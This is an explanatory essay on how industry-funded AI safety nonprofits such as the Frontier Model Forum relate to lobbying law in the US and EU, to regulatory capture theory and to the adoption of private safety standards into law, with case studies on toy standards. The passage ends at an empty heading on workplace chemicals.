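# How Industry-Funded Safety Nonprofits Shape AI Regulation

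## What are these organisations, and in what sense do they not lobby?

An industry-funded safety nonprofit has a stated safety purpose and is funded mainly by the companies whose products it covers. Such nonprofits are well established outside computing. American nuclear operators founded one in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and oil companies founded another after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. These bodies write recommended practices, pay for research and pass safety information between competitors that might otherwise not share it. They also deal with governments, which often know less about a technology than the firms that sell it.

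The best-known industry-funded AI safety nonprofit is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which four companies set up in July 2023. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels were working on rules for these models in the same period, and the Forum has published guidance on many of the same matters. The Forum says it does not lobby. That can be true even if it does a good deal to affect legislation, because American law defines lobbying much more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech.

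### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. *Frontier Model Forum*, Google's copy of the shared announcement, set out four aims: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers and others, and applications to problems such as climate change and cancer detection. The founders also offered to feed the Forum's work into government processes, including the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the OECD's work on AI risks and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. Contact with governments was therefore part of the plan from the start. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to its present six.

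Few other firms could join the Frontier Model Forum. For membership purposes, it defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. According to its *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can build or deploy such models at scale, publicly acknowledge that they pose risks to society, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to at least three years of financial support. These conditions require companies to make real commitments on safety, but they also restrict membership to large developers, excluding universities, consumer groups and small firms.

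The Forum's members fund it and choose its board. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax return, which the nonprofit-data site Siviq reproduces. The return covers July 2023 to June 2024 and lists $2,000,000 in membership dues, nearly all of that year's revenue, and about $1.03 million in spending. The Forum hired its executive director, Chris Meserole, in October 2023, and he was its only employee until the following March. He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he ran the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative. Revenue rose to $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

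The same report lists the six company directors with their job titles. Anthropic's is its head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's is head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's is director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's is head of national security policy. Microsoft's is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director from its cloud business. For at least four of the six, dealing with governments or government policy is a main part of the job, and none has a title in research or engineering. This is weak evidence about what the Forum does, since a company might well pick a policy person to supervise a body that writes safety guidance. But some of the people who oversee the Forum's work also represent their employers' interests to governments, which affects how much weight to put on the separation between the two activities.

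Outsiders have a smaller place in the Frontier Model Forum's structure than its founders first described. In the 2023 announcement, the founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". In 2024 the Forum still expected a global advisory board, with members from academia and civil society, to inform its work. Its current governance description mentions only the executive director and the operating board. Outside advisers may still have a voice, and the Forum does hold working groups with external experts. But according to its published description, nobody outside the member companies and the Forum's own staff has a formal role in running it.

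The Forum mostly produces documents. It has issued briefs and technical reports on how to test models for dangerous capabilities, where to set thresholds, and what belongs in a frontier AI framework, which is a developer's published account of how it tests for and limits severe risks from its models. Since March 2025 its members have had an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund for outside research, to which the four founders and several philanthropies contributed. The fund gave $4 million to twelve recipients in a first round and more than $5.2 million to eleven in a second, in November 2025. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed it at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, so an industry body now directly handles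 grants for independent work on its members' products.

### Neighbouring bodies

The 2023 announcement also praised two older groups, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, as "multi-stakeholder efforts". Large technology companies started the Partnership on AI as a charity in 2016, and company representatives share its board with academics and people from civil society organisations. MLCommons grew out of a shared set of tests for measuring how fast computers run machine-learning tasks, and it now publishes safety benchmarks as well. Its members include chip makers, cloud providers and academics. Both groups take corporate money, but they admit a much wider range of participants than the Forum, which should make it harder for a handful of developers to decide what either one publishes. However, a body with many kinds of member may find it difficult to agree on anything specific, or to get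 companies to share sensitive test results in front of critics.

The Forum's legal form is closer to that of a trade association. It falls under Section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues. So does the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest lobbying spenders in Washington, but the two have chosen different activities. The Forum is less like a political action committee, which raises money to affect elections. Many of these committees fall under Section 527, which ProPublica describes as covering groups whose primary purpose is to influence who wins or holds public office. A 527 may run advertisements against a senator, but nothing in the Forum's tax return or annual report suggests that it does anything similar.

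Advocacy nonprofits contrast more sharply with the Forum. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined many other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in a letter to the leaders and members of the US Senate (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits of AI models, and a federal law that would leave states free to go further. Each request concerns the content of a bill, and the signatories are named, so anyone who disagrees knows whom to argue with. The Forum's publications contain recommendations to developers, and readers have to work out for themselves what these would mean if a legislature adopted them.

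A newer kind of body may soon join these. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The model is FINRA, the industry-run regulator of American stockbrokers. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wrote that the money would "likely mostly come from industry". *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The plan therefore differs greatly from FINRA, which a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises.

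The planned authority would go further than the Forum. It would write rules for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would accredit auditors. Its backers hope to launch it by early 2027, but its enforcement powers are still undefined. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, adds that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. It also cites a person who had taken part in the Forum's work and doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His firm competes with them, so he has an interest in the matter.

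### What American law counts as lobbying

The main federal statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, requires registration and public reports but does not forbid anything the Forum might want to do. Its central term, "lobbying contact", means a spoken or written communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about making or changing federal legislation, rules or policy, running a federal programme, or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. An organisation that lobbies through its own employees is its own client. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and White House staff, and senior officials and political appointees in the agencies. Most career civil servants are not covered, so a call to a staff scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes much of the government's technical guidance on AI, is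 not normally a lobbying contact, whatever its subject.

The Act then removes a list of communications from the definition:

- testimony to a committee, subcommittee or task force of Congress
- written comments in a public proceeding, and answers to an agency's published request for comments
- written information that a covered official has specifically asked for
- speeches, articles and other material open to the public

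These exclusions make sense because testimony and comments are already on the public record, and a disclosure law is meant to reveal contacts that are not. Officials would also get less useful information if everyone who answered their questions counted as a lobbyist. Still, the exclusions cover most of what a technical body with an interest in legislation would do anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, lists "Public Comments" on its website alongside issue briefs and technical reports, and such comments are compatible with a policy against lobbying as the Act defines it.

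Even an organisation that makes lobbying contacts may not have to register. Under the Act, a paid employee is a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for the client on lobbying activities over three months. Lobbying activities include the contacts themselves, preparation for them, and research that the organisation intends, when it does the work, for use in a contact. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register once its lobbying expenses pass a threshold, which has been $16,000 a quarter since 2025. A full-time employee works about 520 hours in a quarter, so someone who spends 100 of those hours on lobbying activities is not a lobbyist under the Act.

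Tax law has separate rules, which depend heavily on the type of nonprofit. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, whose donors can usually deduct their gifts. It may not devote a substantial part of its efforts to lobbying. Because "substantial" is hard to apply, Congress offered charities a numerical alternative. According to the accounting firm Hawkins Ash, a charity that chooses it can spend on lobbying an amount equal to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, up to a cap. A charity with such spending of $3 million a year, about the size of the Forum's revenue, could spend $300,000 on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $75,000).

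A 501(c)(6) has no such ceiling on lobbying that serves its members' common business interest. But companies cannot deduct the part of their dues that pays for lobbying, so the organisation must either tell them how large that part is or pay a "proxy tax" itself. Guidance issued in 2004 by the IRS, the US tax authority, exempts organisations whose only lobbying is in-house and costs no more than $2,000 a year.

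The Forum's abstention from lobbying is therefore its own policy, which its members could drop without changing its tax status. The available tax record is consistent with that policy. In its return for the year to June 2024, the Forum ticked the box for organisations whose only lobbying was in-house and within the $2,000 limit. According to JMCO's *Form 990 Article Series 03*, an accountants' guide, that answer means in-house costs of $2,000 or less and no other lobbying expenditure, so an organisation that had spent nothing could also give it. A self-completed form for one early year is limited evidence, but it suggests the Forum spent close to nothing on lobbying.

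Tax law is also stricter than the Lobbying Disclosure Act about testimony, which matters for expert bodies. Under the tax rules on dues, voluntary testimony counts as lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Neither law treats a witness who only explains how developers test models as lobbying. If the same witness urges the committee to pass a particular bill, the Act still exempts the appearance, but the cost of preparing it becomes a lobbying expense for tax purposes. A body with a no-lobbying policy therefore has a good reason to keep its testimony technical.

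The Forum's members have no such policy. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the investigative arm of the Project On Government Oversight, added up new disclosures in October 2026 and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia had spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter alone. That is two and a half times the Forum's revenue for a whole year, though Nvidia is not a member. Defenders can fairly say that companies with this much capacity do not need a small nonprofit to lobby for them. Critics can reply that a body outside the lobbying operation is useful to the companies because officials hear its advice differently.

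### The European definition

The European Union classifies activities by their purpose. Its Transparency Register, based on a 2021 agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, covers activities that interest representatives carry out to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. Examples in the agreement include meetings and events, contributions to consultations and hearings, communication campaigns, and the preparation of position papers, amendments or research. The agreement also exempts some activities, including answers to a direct and specific request from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise. Interest representatives must register to get certain kinds of access, such as a meeting with a commissioner.

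Under this definition, an organisation could truthfully deny lobbying in the American sense and still need an entry in the register before its director could meet a commissioner. The Forum's account of its governance does not mention the register, so it is unclear whether the Forum has an entry.

### One year of an imaginary body

Suppose six AI developers fund a 501(c)(6) called the Model Safety Institute, which has ten employees and does the same kind of work in Washington and Brussels. This is how one year of its activities would fall under the two regimes.

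| Activity | Washington: a lobbying contact? | Brussels: a covered activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a technical report on testing models for biological risks | No, the material is open to the public | Yes, if the aim is to influence EU policy |
| Sends its director to speak at a legislative committee's hearing | No, the Act exempts testimony | Yes |
| Files written comments in an official consultation | No | Yes |
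| Answers a legislator's written request for specific test data | No | No, the request was direct and specific |
| Holds monthly calls with career technical staff about future guidance | Normally no, the staff are not covered officials | Yes |
| Hosts a public panel on safety frameworks and invites officials | No, unless someone presses a covered official on policy in conversation | Yes, if the aim is to influence EU policy |
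| Asks a legislator's aide to change the definition of "frontier model" in a bill | Yes | Yes |

Only the last of the seven items is a lobbying contact in Washington, while six can count in Brussels. Even that contact would probably not appear in any public register, because one meeting and a day of preparation take far less than a fifth of anyone's time over a quarter. If the institute wrote its technical report for use in the meeting with the aide, however, the hours spent on the report would count as lobbying activity under the American Act, and the institute could have to register if the aide was one of several such contacts. An outsider would find it hard to prove that the report was written for that purpose.

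The ordinary meaning of "lobbying" is closer to the Brussels definition. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the newly launched Forum possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard's Kennedy School and has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He expected lawmakers to treat the Forum "cautiously, but also take advantage of it", since someone who has built a system will always know more about it than an outside regulator. Fagan did not blame the companies for this. He thought policymakers were responsible for preventing undue influence, and that only they had the power to make the rules.

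Both descriptions of the Forum can be right, and the dispute over the word "lobbying" matters less than what such a body can do while keeping to its policy. It can write standards and recommended practices, as the Forum does in its technical reports, and legislators or regulators may later cite or copy them. It can give expert testimony, as the Forum did before Congress in 2026, to officials who have few other sources for the same information. It can also concentrate on certain dangers (for the Forum, mainly chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats) until lawmakers come to see those as the ones an AI safety law should cover.

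## How could anyone show that such a body changed a law?

Suppose the imaginary Model Safety Institute publishes a guide advising AI developers to test their own models and publish a summary of their methods. At the time, a state legislature is considering a bill that would require independent auditors to test every frontier model before release. A year later, the legislature drops the audit requirement and passes a law that requires only a published summary, much as the guide advised. The six companies that fund the institute are pleased, and critics say the industry wrote the law.

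The match between the guide and the law is weak evidence for the critics' claim, though they may be right. Legislators may have dropped the audits because they could not find enough qualified auditors, because the governor threatened a veto, or because the companies' own lobbyists objected. They may have read the guide and correctly judged that it was good advice. Scholars have argued for decades about how to tell such cases apart, mostly in the literature on regulatory capture.

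### Regulatory capture since Stigler

The usual starting point is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as something that industries try to obtain from the state, much as they buy other goods. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the state can offer a firm subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. A company may gain enough from one such rule to spend money on politics to get it, while each voter loses only a little and has little reason to find out. Stigler concluded that regulation was, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit, though he allowed that not every large industry gets all it wants.

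Some of Stigler's evidence came from the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the 1930s. States with shorter rail freight hauls had stricter limits. Trucks competed hardest with railways over short distances, so he took the pattern as a sign that the railways had obtained protection. Carrigan and Coglianese describe another explanation that fits equally well. Thinly populated states need longer freight hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about road safety might have set the same limits.

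Stigler defended this way of reasoning and thought researchers should infer a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture too easy to find. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for a winner will almost certainly find one. They define capture more strictly, as occurring when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. It can happen while legislators write a law or while an agency applies it.

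Their definition also covers more kinds of outcome. Stigler was mainly concerned with incumbents who wanted regulation to keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss think that "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken or prevent regulation, has caused most of the concern in recent decades. They also discuss "cultural" capture, a term from the legal scholar James Kwak, in which officials adopt an industry's assumptions and vocabulary and may sincerely believe they are serving the public. This version is most relevant to a safety nonprofit, whose main products are ideas about good practice. Carpenter and Moss still count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately set out to bring it about.

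Capture also varies in degree, and *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same book, gives a formula for separating weak capture from strong. Let B be a rule's benefits, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that would make the rule worth having. Capture is weak if B − K − C is at least η, and strong if it is less than η. Suppose a rule has benefits of 100, costs of 60 and an η of zero. If capture causes a loss of 25, the public still gains 15 and capture is weak. If the loss is 50, the public loses 10 overall and would be better off without the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and they found little credible evidence of it. A safety law that an industry has diluted may therefore still be worth keeping and repairing.

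### What a claim of capture must show

To diagnose capture, Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence of what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted deliberately and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. They accept that such a demanding standard will miss some real cases, but they think people currently diagnose capture far too readily.

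The public interest is the hardest of these to establish. Carpenter and Moss require only an account of it that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. By that measure, an agency that departs from such a statute to suit an industry has moved away from the public interest. This works less well when the content of a new statute is in dispute, as it is with AI, because there may be no earlier law to compare it with. The first draft of a bill can't automatically be treated as the public interest either, since sponsors may ask for more than they expect to get. Critics have to argue for a baseline, such as the harms the legislature said it wanted to prevent, and defenders are entitled to dispute it.

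A 1927 case shows how easily people can misjudge what caused a policy. That year, the US Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. This spared existing stations new competitors, and scholars came to treat it as a classic example of capture. According to Moss and Carpenter, a closer study by Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of capture. There was no sign that broadcasters had applied improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

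The other case has good evidence of motive but none of effect. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission enforcing it would become more inclined to take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one interested observer expected to happen.

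Influence is a weaker claim than capture. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) adopts a standard definition of influence as a causal link between what a group wants and what happens, so a group can have influence whether the public gains or loses. If the Model Safety Institute persuaded legislators to remove an audit that could not have detected anything dangerous, it influenced the law and improved it. If it used a guide it knew was misleading to persuade them to remove an audit that worked, the critics would have a good case for capture. The published guide and the final statute could look the same in both cases.

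### How researchers look for influence

Researchers most often use process-tracing, following a decision through its stages and looking for each link between a group's action and the result. For a law, they can compare successive drafts with the group's publications, correspondence and meeting records. If distinctive wording appears in a guide in March and in an amendment in May, the drafters probably took it from the guide, directly or through someone else. But they might have reached the same rule in other words without the guide, and both texts may have an older source. For example, California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which companies, the Frontier Model Forum and several governments had all promoted by then. A resemblance to what any one of them promoted therefore doesn't show who caused the requirement.

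Missing records also make influence hard to show. Dür warns that private lobbying leaves gaps in the evidence, which a strict researcher may mistake for a sign that nothing happened. A group may do its work before any draft exists. He gives the example of an EU directive that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had shaped the proposal before the European Commission adopted it. This makes it hard to study a body that writes technical guidance, since such guidance may be most useful to officials at that early stage.

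Researchers also disagree about what counts as a lot of influence. In one case Dür discusses, an oil companies' forum opposed a European fund to compensate for oil pollution, and the EU did not create one. The researcher who studied the case still rated the forum's influence as modest because it touched only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that gets what it wants should count as highly influential. His view seems better for AI safety, where a technical definition can determine which models a law covers.

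Another approach is to compare what groups asked for with what they got, for instance by comparing public comments with the final rule. Researchers can do this for many rules at once, and it can detect influence that nobody saw, because successful pressure should affect the outcome whatever channel it took. But it credits a group with results that others caused, and it does not reveal how the influence worked. A group that prevented something worse may appear to have failed. Simple counts also mislead when some issues matter more than others, since a group that wins on a fifth of the points may have won on all those it cared about. In American rulemaking, studies that compare large volumes of comments with final rules have found at best weak associations, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*.

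Interviews and surveys can cover private channels that leave no documents, but they measure what people believe about influence. Lobbyists may exaggerate to impress their members, and officials like to say that nobody sways them. Dür reports that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain about the other's power.

Natural experiments offer the best evidence on cause where they exist. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes the pressure on officials for reasons unrelated to the decision under study. The closest work in Moss and Carpenter's book is Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer's study of how the federal mine safety agency responded to accidents. They found that political appointees and public attention affected enforcement, as well as the industry's influence. A single statute is hard to study this way because nobody can observe the same legislature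 without the nonprofit. A researcher could compare states that consulted such a body with states that did not, but those states would probably differ in other ways too.

Dür thinks process-tracing tends to underestimate influence and that comparing a group's wishes with policy outcomes tends to overestimate it. He recommends combining methods, though he admits the results may conflict.

### What experts told Wei and colleagues

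The best-known attempt to study capture in American AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), relied mainly on interviews. The researchers held 17 in January and February 2024, including one with a group, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from civil society, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked what was missing and which ways mattered most at the time.

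These were the channels that interviewees named most often, with descriptions condensed from the definitions that Wei and colleagues used.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems, goals and measures policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Taking part directly in policymaking, through lobbying, meetings or hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
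| Information management | Withholding information or sharing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for expertise or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists or what they publish | 7 |

Agenda-setting included promoting default standards, and some interviewees thought companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to codify what they already did, which would spare them new costs while requiring competitors "to be operating at that level". Another interviewee thought that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it. An organisation that publishes the agreed view of six leading developers is well placed to supply that consensus. Most interviewees worried that regulation would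 be too weak or would never arrive, and only three discussed companies using it against competitors.

The counts show how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much it affected any law. The sample was small and not random, and giving interviewees a list of channels may have encouraged them to find examples for each. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it was. The interviewees also had no agreed baseline, since they named 14 different goals for AI regulation. The interviews took place before the American frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026, so they record what experts expected or had seen elsewhere and cannot settle who shaped those laws.

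In a newer, less cautious study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) say that AI companies' influence threatens the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they analysed news articles about large global AI events and identified 27 established patterns of "corporate capture". News coverage is a reasonable source for what companies said and did in public, but it will seldom show what officials would have written without the companies' influence. A catalogue of this kind is therefore better evidence of attempts to influence laws than of results.

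### Knowledge that regulators lack

Defenders of industry involvement argue that nobody outside the industry knows enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for some safety measures, such as checking training data for security problems, making models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, and monitoring use for illicit requests. He adds that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly with one another, so they need a government or private body as an intermediary. Legislators who ignored these companies might require tests that do not work.

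Others reply that lawmakers' dependence on industry for information is itself the danger. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed information they need about fast-moving technology, so the largest technology firms are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson wants lawmakers to rely on general law and pass fewer technology-specific rules. Wei and colleagues have a similar worry but recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society. Their interviewees said that companies withheld important facts about their models and publicised favourable examples. One recalled that former officials hired by a cryptocurrency exchange gave Congress useful information mixed with points that served the company.

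The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, used a theoretical model to show that decisions on complex subjects can seem to favour industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest, because regulators need information that only firms have. Those decisions may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. Relying on firms for information therefore doesn't prove that regulators have been captured, but it makes capture harder to detect, because officials with no other source cannot easily tell whether advice is sound or merely suits the firms.

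### Tests for a particular case

Someone who says that an industry-funded safety nonprofit influenced a law should be able to answer four questions:

- Which provision changed, and between which versions of the text?
- Did the nonprofit's proposal come first, and does the law share wording or a design choice with it that has no older public source?
- Do records from the time show that the drafters received the proposal and used it?
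- What else could explain the change, including the member companies' own lobbying, and what evidence counts against that explanation?

A claim of capture needs answers to two more:

- What did the public interest require, on an account that opponents could test, and did the change leave the public worse off?
- What evidence is there that the nonprofit or its funders knowingly sought that result, beyond the fact that they benefited?

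## How does a private safety standard become binding law?

Influence on a law is easiest to prove when the law names the private document it relies on. American toy law, for example, requires toys to meet ASTM F963, a standard published by a private organisation, so anyone can see where the rules came from without comparing drafts of the statute or searching officials' correspondence. It is harder to find out who shaped the standard, and whether it made the public safer than rules written by officials would have.

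F963 is a consensus standard, meaning a technical rule that members of a private body agree on under set procedures. Such standards cover products as varied as electrical wiring and ladders, and they are voluntary until a law or contract makes them binding. Governments adopt them partly to save time and money. The standards already exist, most manufacturers know them, and a regulator with a handful of engineers could seldom write better ones.

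### From proposal to publication

ASTM International's procedures are fairly typical of standards bodies. A proposal to change its toy standard may come from a manufacturer, a testing laboratory, a consumer group or the staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for toys. Proposals often follow a run of injuries. If the toy subcommittee takes up the proposal, a small task group of volunteers drafts the text and settles most of the substance. These volunteers tend to be people whose employers have a direct reason to give them time for the work.

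The draft then goes to a written ballot, first in the subcommittee and then in the main committee on consumer products. Each organisation has one vote, however many people it sends, and at least 60% of voters must return their ballots. Among those who vote yes or no, two-thirds must approve in the subcommittee and 90% in the main committee. Suppose a main committee has 200 votes and 130 come back, with 94 in favour, 6 against and 30 abstentions. The return rate is 65% and the approval rate is 94%, so the draft meets both thresholds. But the six objectors must each give written reasons, and the subcommittee must address each objection. It can change the text or vote by two-thirds that an objection is unpersuasive. Another ASTM committee checks that everyone followed the procedure. ASTM then publishes the standard with the year of approval in its name, so F963-23 is the edition approved in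 2023.

ASTM membership costs little more than $100 a year, which keeps few people out. Time is a larger barrier. A toy company's safety engineer drafts text, answers objections and travels to meetings as part of a salaried job, and government staff attend at public expense. A parent or a volunteer from a consumer group must find the time and the travel money. ASTM's balance rules limit producers' voting power, but they don't ensure that anyone else takes part in the drafting.

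### How a standard gains legal force

Federal agencies usually adopt a private standard through incorporation by reference. The agency names the document in a regulation, which gives the document the force of law. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 made this the norm by requiring agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical, and to explain any decision to use something else. *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, gives guidance on carrying out this policy. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, many commenters on the 2016 revision wanted agencies to have room to use standards from less traditional processes, particularly in fast-moving technologies. That matters for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose member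 companies produce its reports without an open ballot.

An agency that names a private standard in a regulation also has to decide whether later revisions will apply. Federal regulations normally use a fixed reference, which covers only one edition, because the Office of the Federal Register approves a particular edition and later changes have no legal effect until the agency acts again. An updating reference also covers future editions. This keeps the law current, but it lets a private committee change people's legal duties without government review, and American courts have often been suspicious of that.

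One private list of limits for chemicals in workplace air illustrates how much the choice matters in practice. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) publishes these threshold limit values (TLVs) every year, and many governments have used them. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011) describes how various places referred to the list in about 1986.

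| Place | TLV list in use | Effect when ACGIH changed a limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1968 list | None, unless the government made a new rule |
| Philippines | 1970 list, with separate limits for vinyl chloride and lead | None |
| New Brunswick, Canada | The issue current on the day of an infraction | The new limit applied at once |
| Ireland | Latest list, as guidance outside the law | Normal practice changed but the law did not |

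A legislature can also make a standard mandatory by naming it in a statute, as Congress did with toys. This takes the decision away from the agency, which can be useful when the agency has been slow to act, but a mistake in the standard may then be hard to correct.

Some laws leave a standard voluntary but reward those who follow it, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to one of several listed frameworks, some from government and some from private bodies. A business that protects its data in another way breaks no rule, but it cannot use this defence. The EU similarly presumes that products meeting its harmonised standards conform to the law, and it has extended this presumption to AI. Companies remain free to do something else, but few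 lawyers would advise it, so the body that writes the standard may come close to setting the legal requirement.

An industry can avoid a mandatory standard by producing an adequate voluntary one in time. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing its own if compliance would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to comply.

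Courts may use a standard even when no statute or regulation backs it. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. An industry's own standard is useful evidence of what careful companies do, but it does not settle the question. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges that sank in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tugs had them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires.

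Companies recognized early that safety standards could help them in court. In 1935 a group of industrialists met to plan a response to lawsuits over dust diseases, and the next year they set up the Air Hygiene Foundation, an industry-funded safety nonprofit with about 200 corporations and trade associations as members. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote the plan, which called for authoritative dust standards that "will act as a defense against personal injury suits". The founders may well have wanted to protect workers too. A good standard can protect workers and help companies in court, so motive is a poor guide to whether a particular standard is good.

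### Toys

In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys in the United States, many of them because of lead paint or small magnets that children could swallow. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, and section 106 made ASTM's toy standard, F963, a federal requirement. The 2007 edition became mandatory on 10 February 2009, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys*. ASTM's *Safer Children's Toys* explained that day that the agency was meanwhile to study how well the standard worked and issue its own requirements.

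Congress also required ASTM to notify the CPSC when it revises the standard. The CPSC then has 90 days to object that a change does not improve safety. If the agency does not object, the revision automatically becomes binding 180 days after the notice, according to *ASTM F963 Toy Safety Standard Revised* by the testing company Bureau Veritas.

The CPSC has used this power sparingly. ASTM revised the standard in 2008, 2011, 2016, 2017 and 2023. When the agency accepted the 2017 edition, it left out a provision on testing toys that make sounds. The current rule, the agency's *16 CFR 1250.2* (2024), also leaves out parts of F963 that only restate existing federal requirements, such as the section on flammability. Anyone can read the standard for free on ASTM's website but cannot download it. In December 2025, the agency's *Safety Standard for Toys* (2025) went beyond the private text by adding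 requirements for water beads, which swell in liquid and can block a child's intestines.

Large toymakers had good commercial reasons to accept these changes. They had helped write F963 and generally followed it already, so the new law cost them less than it cost competitors who did not follow it. Makers of handmade toys protested that the Act's testing requirements could put them out of business, and Congress gave small producers some relief in 2011. This pattern fits Stigler's theory of regulation, but the result is hard to call capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because consumer groups also wanted a compulsory minimum. Congress also settled the most disputed questions itself instead of leaving them to ASTM, writing limits on lead and on plastic softeners called phthalates into the Act.

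There is less evidence on how many injuries the change prevented. If most toys already met F963, making it mandatory may have done little for children beyond catching the worst sellers. The gains from lead limits and compulsory testing came from other parts of the Act. The toy case shows that an agency can keep a private standard up to date and under public control, but not that the standard made toys much safer.

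### Workplace chemicals

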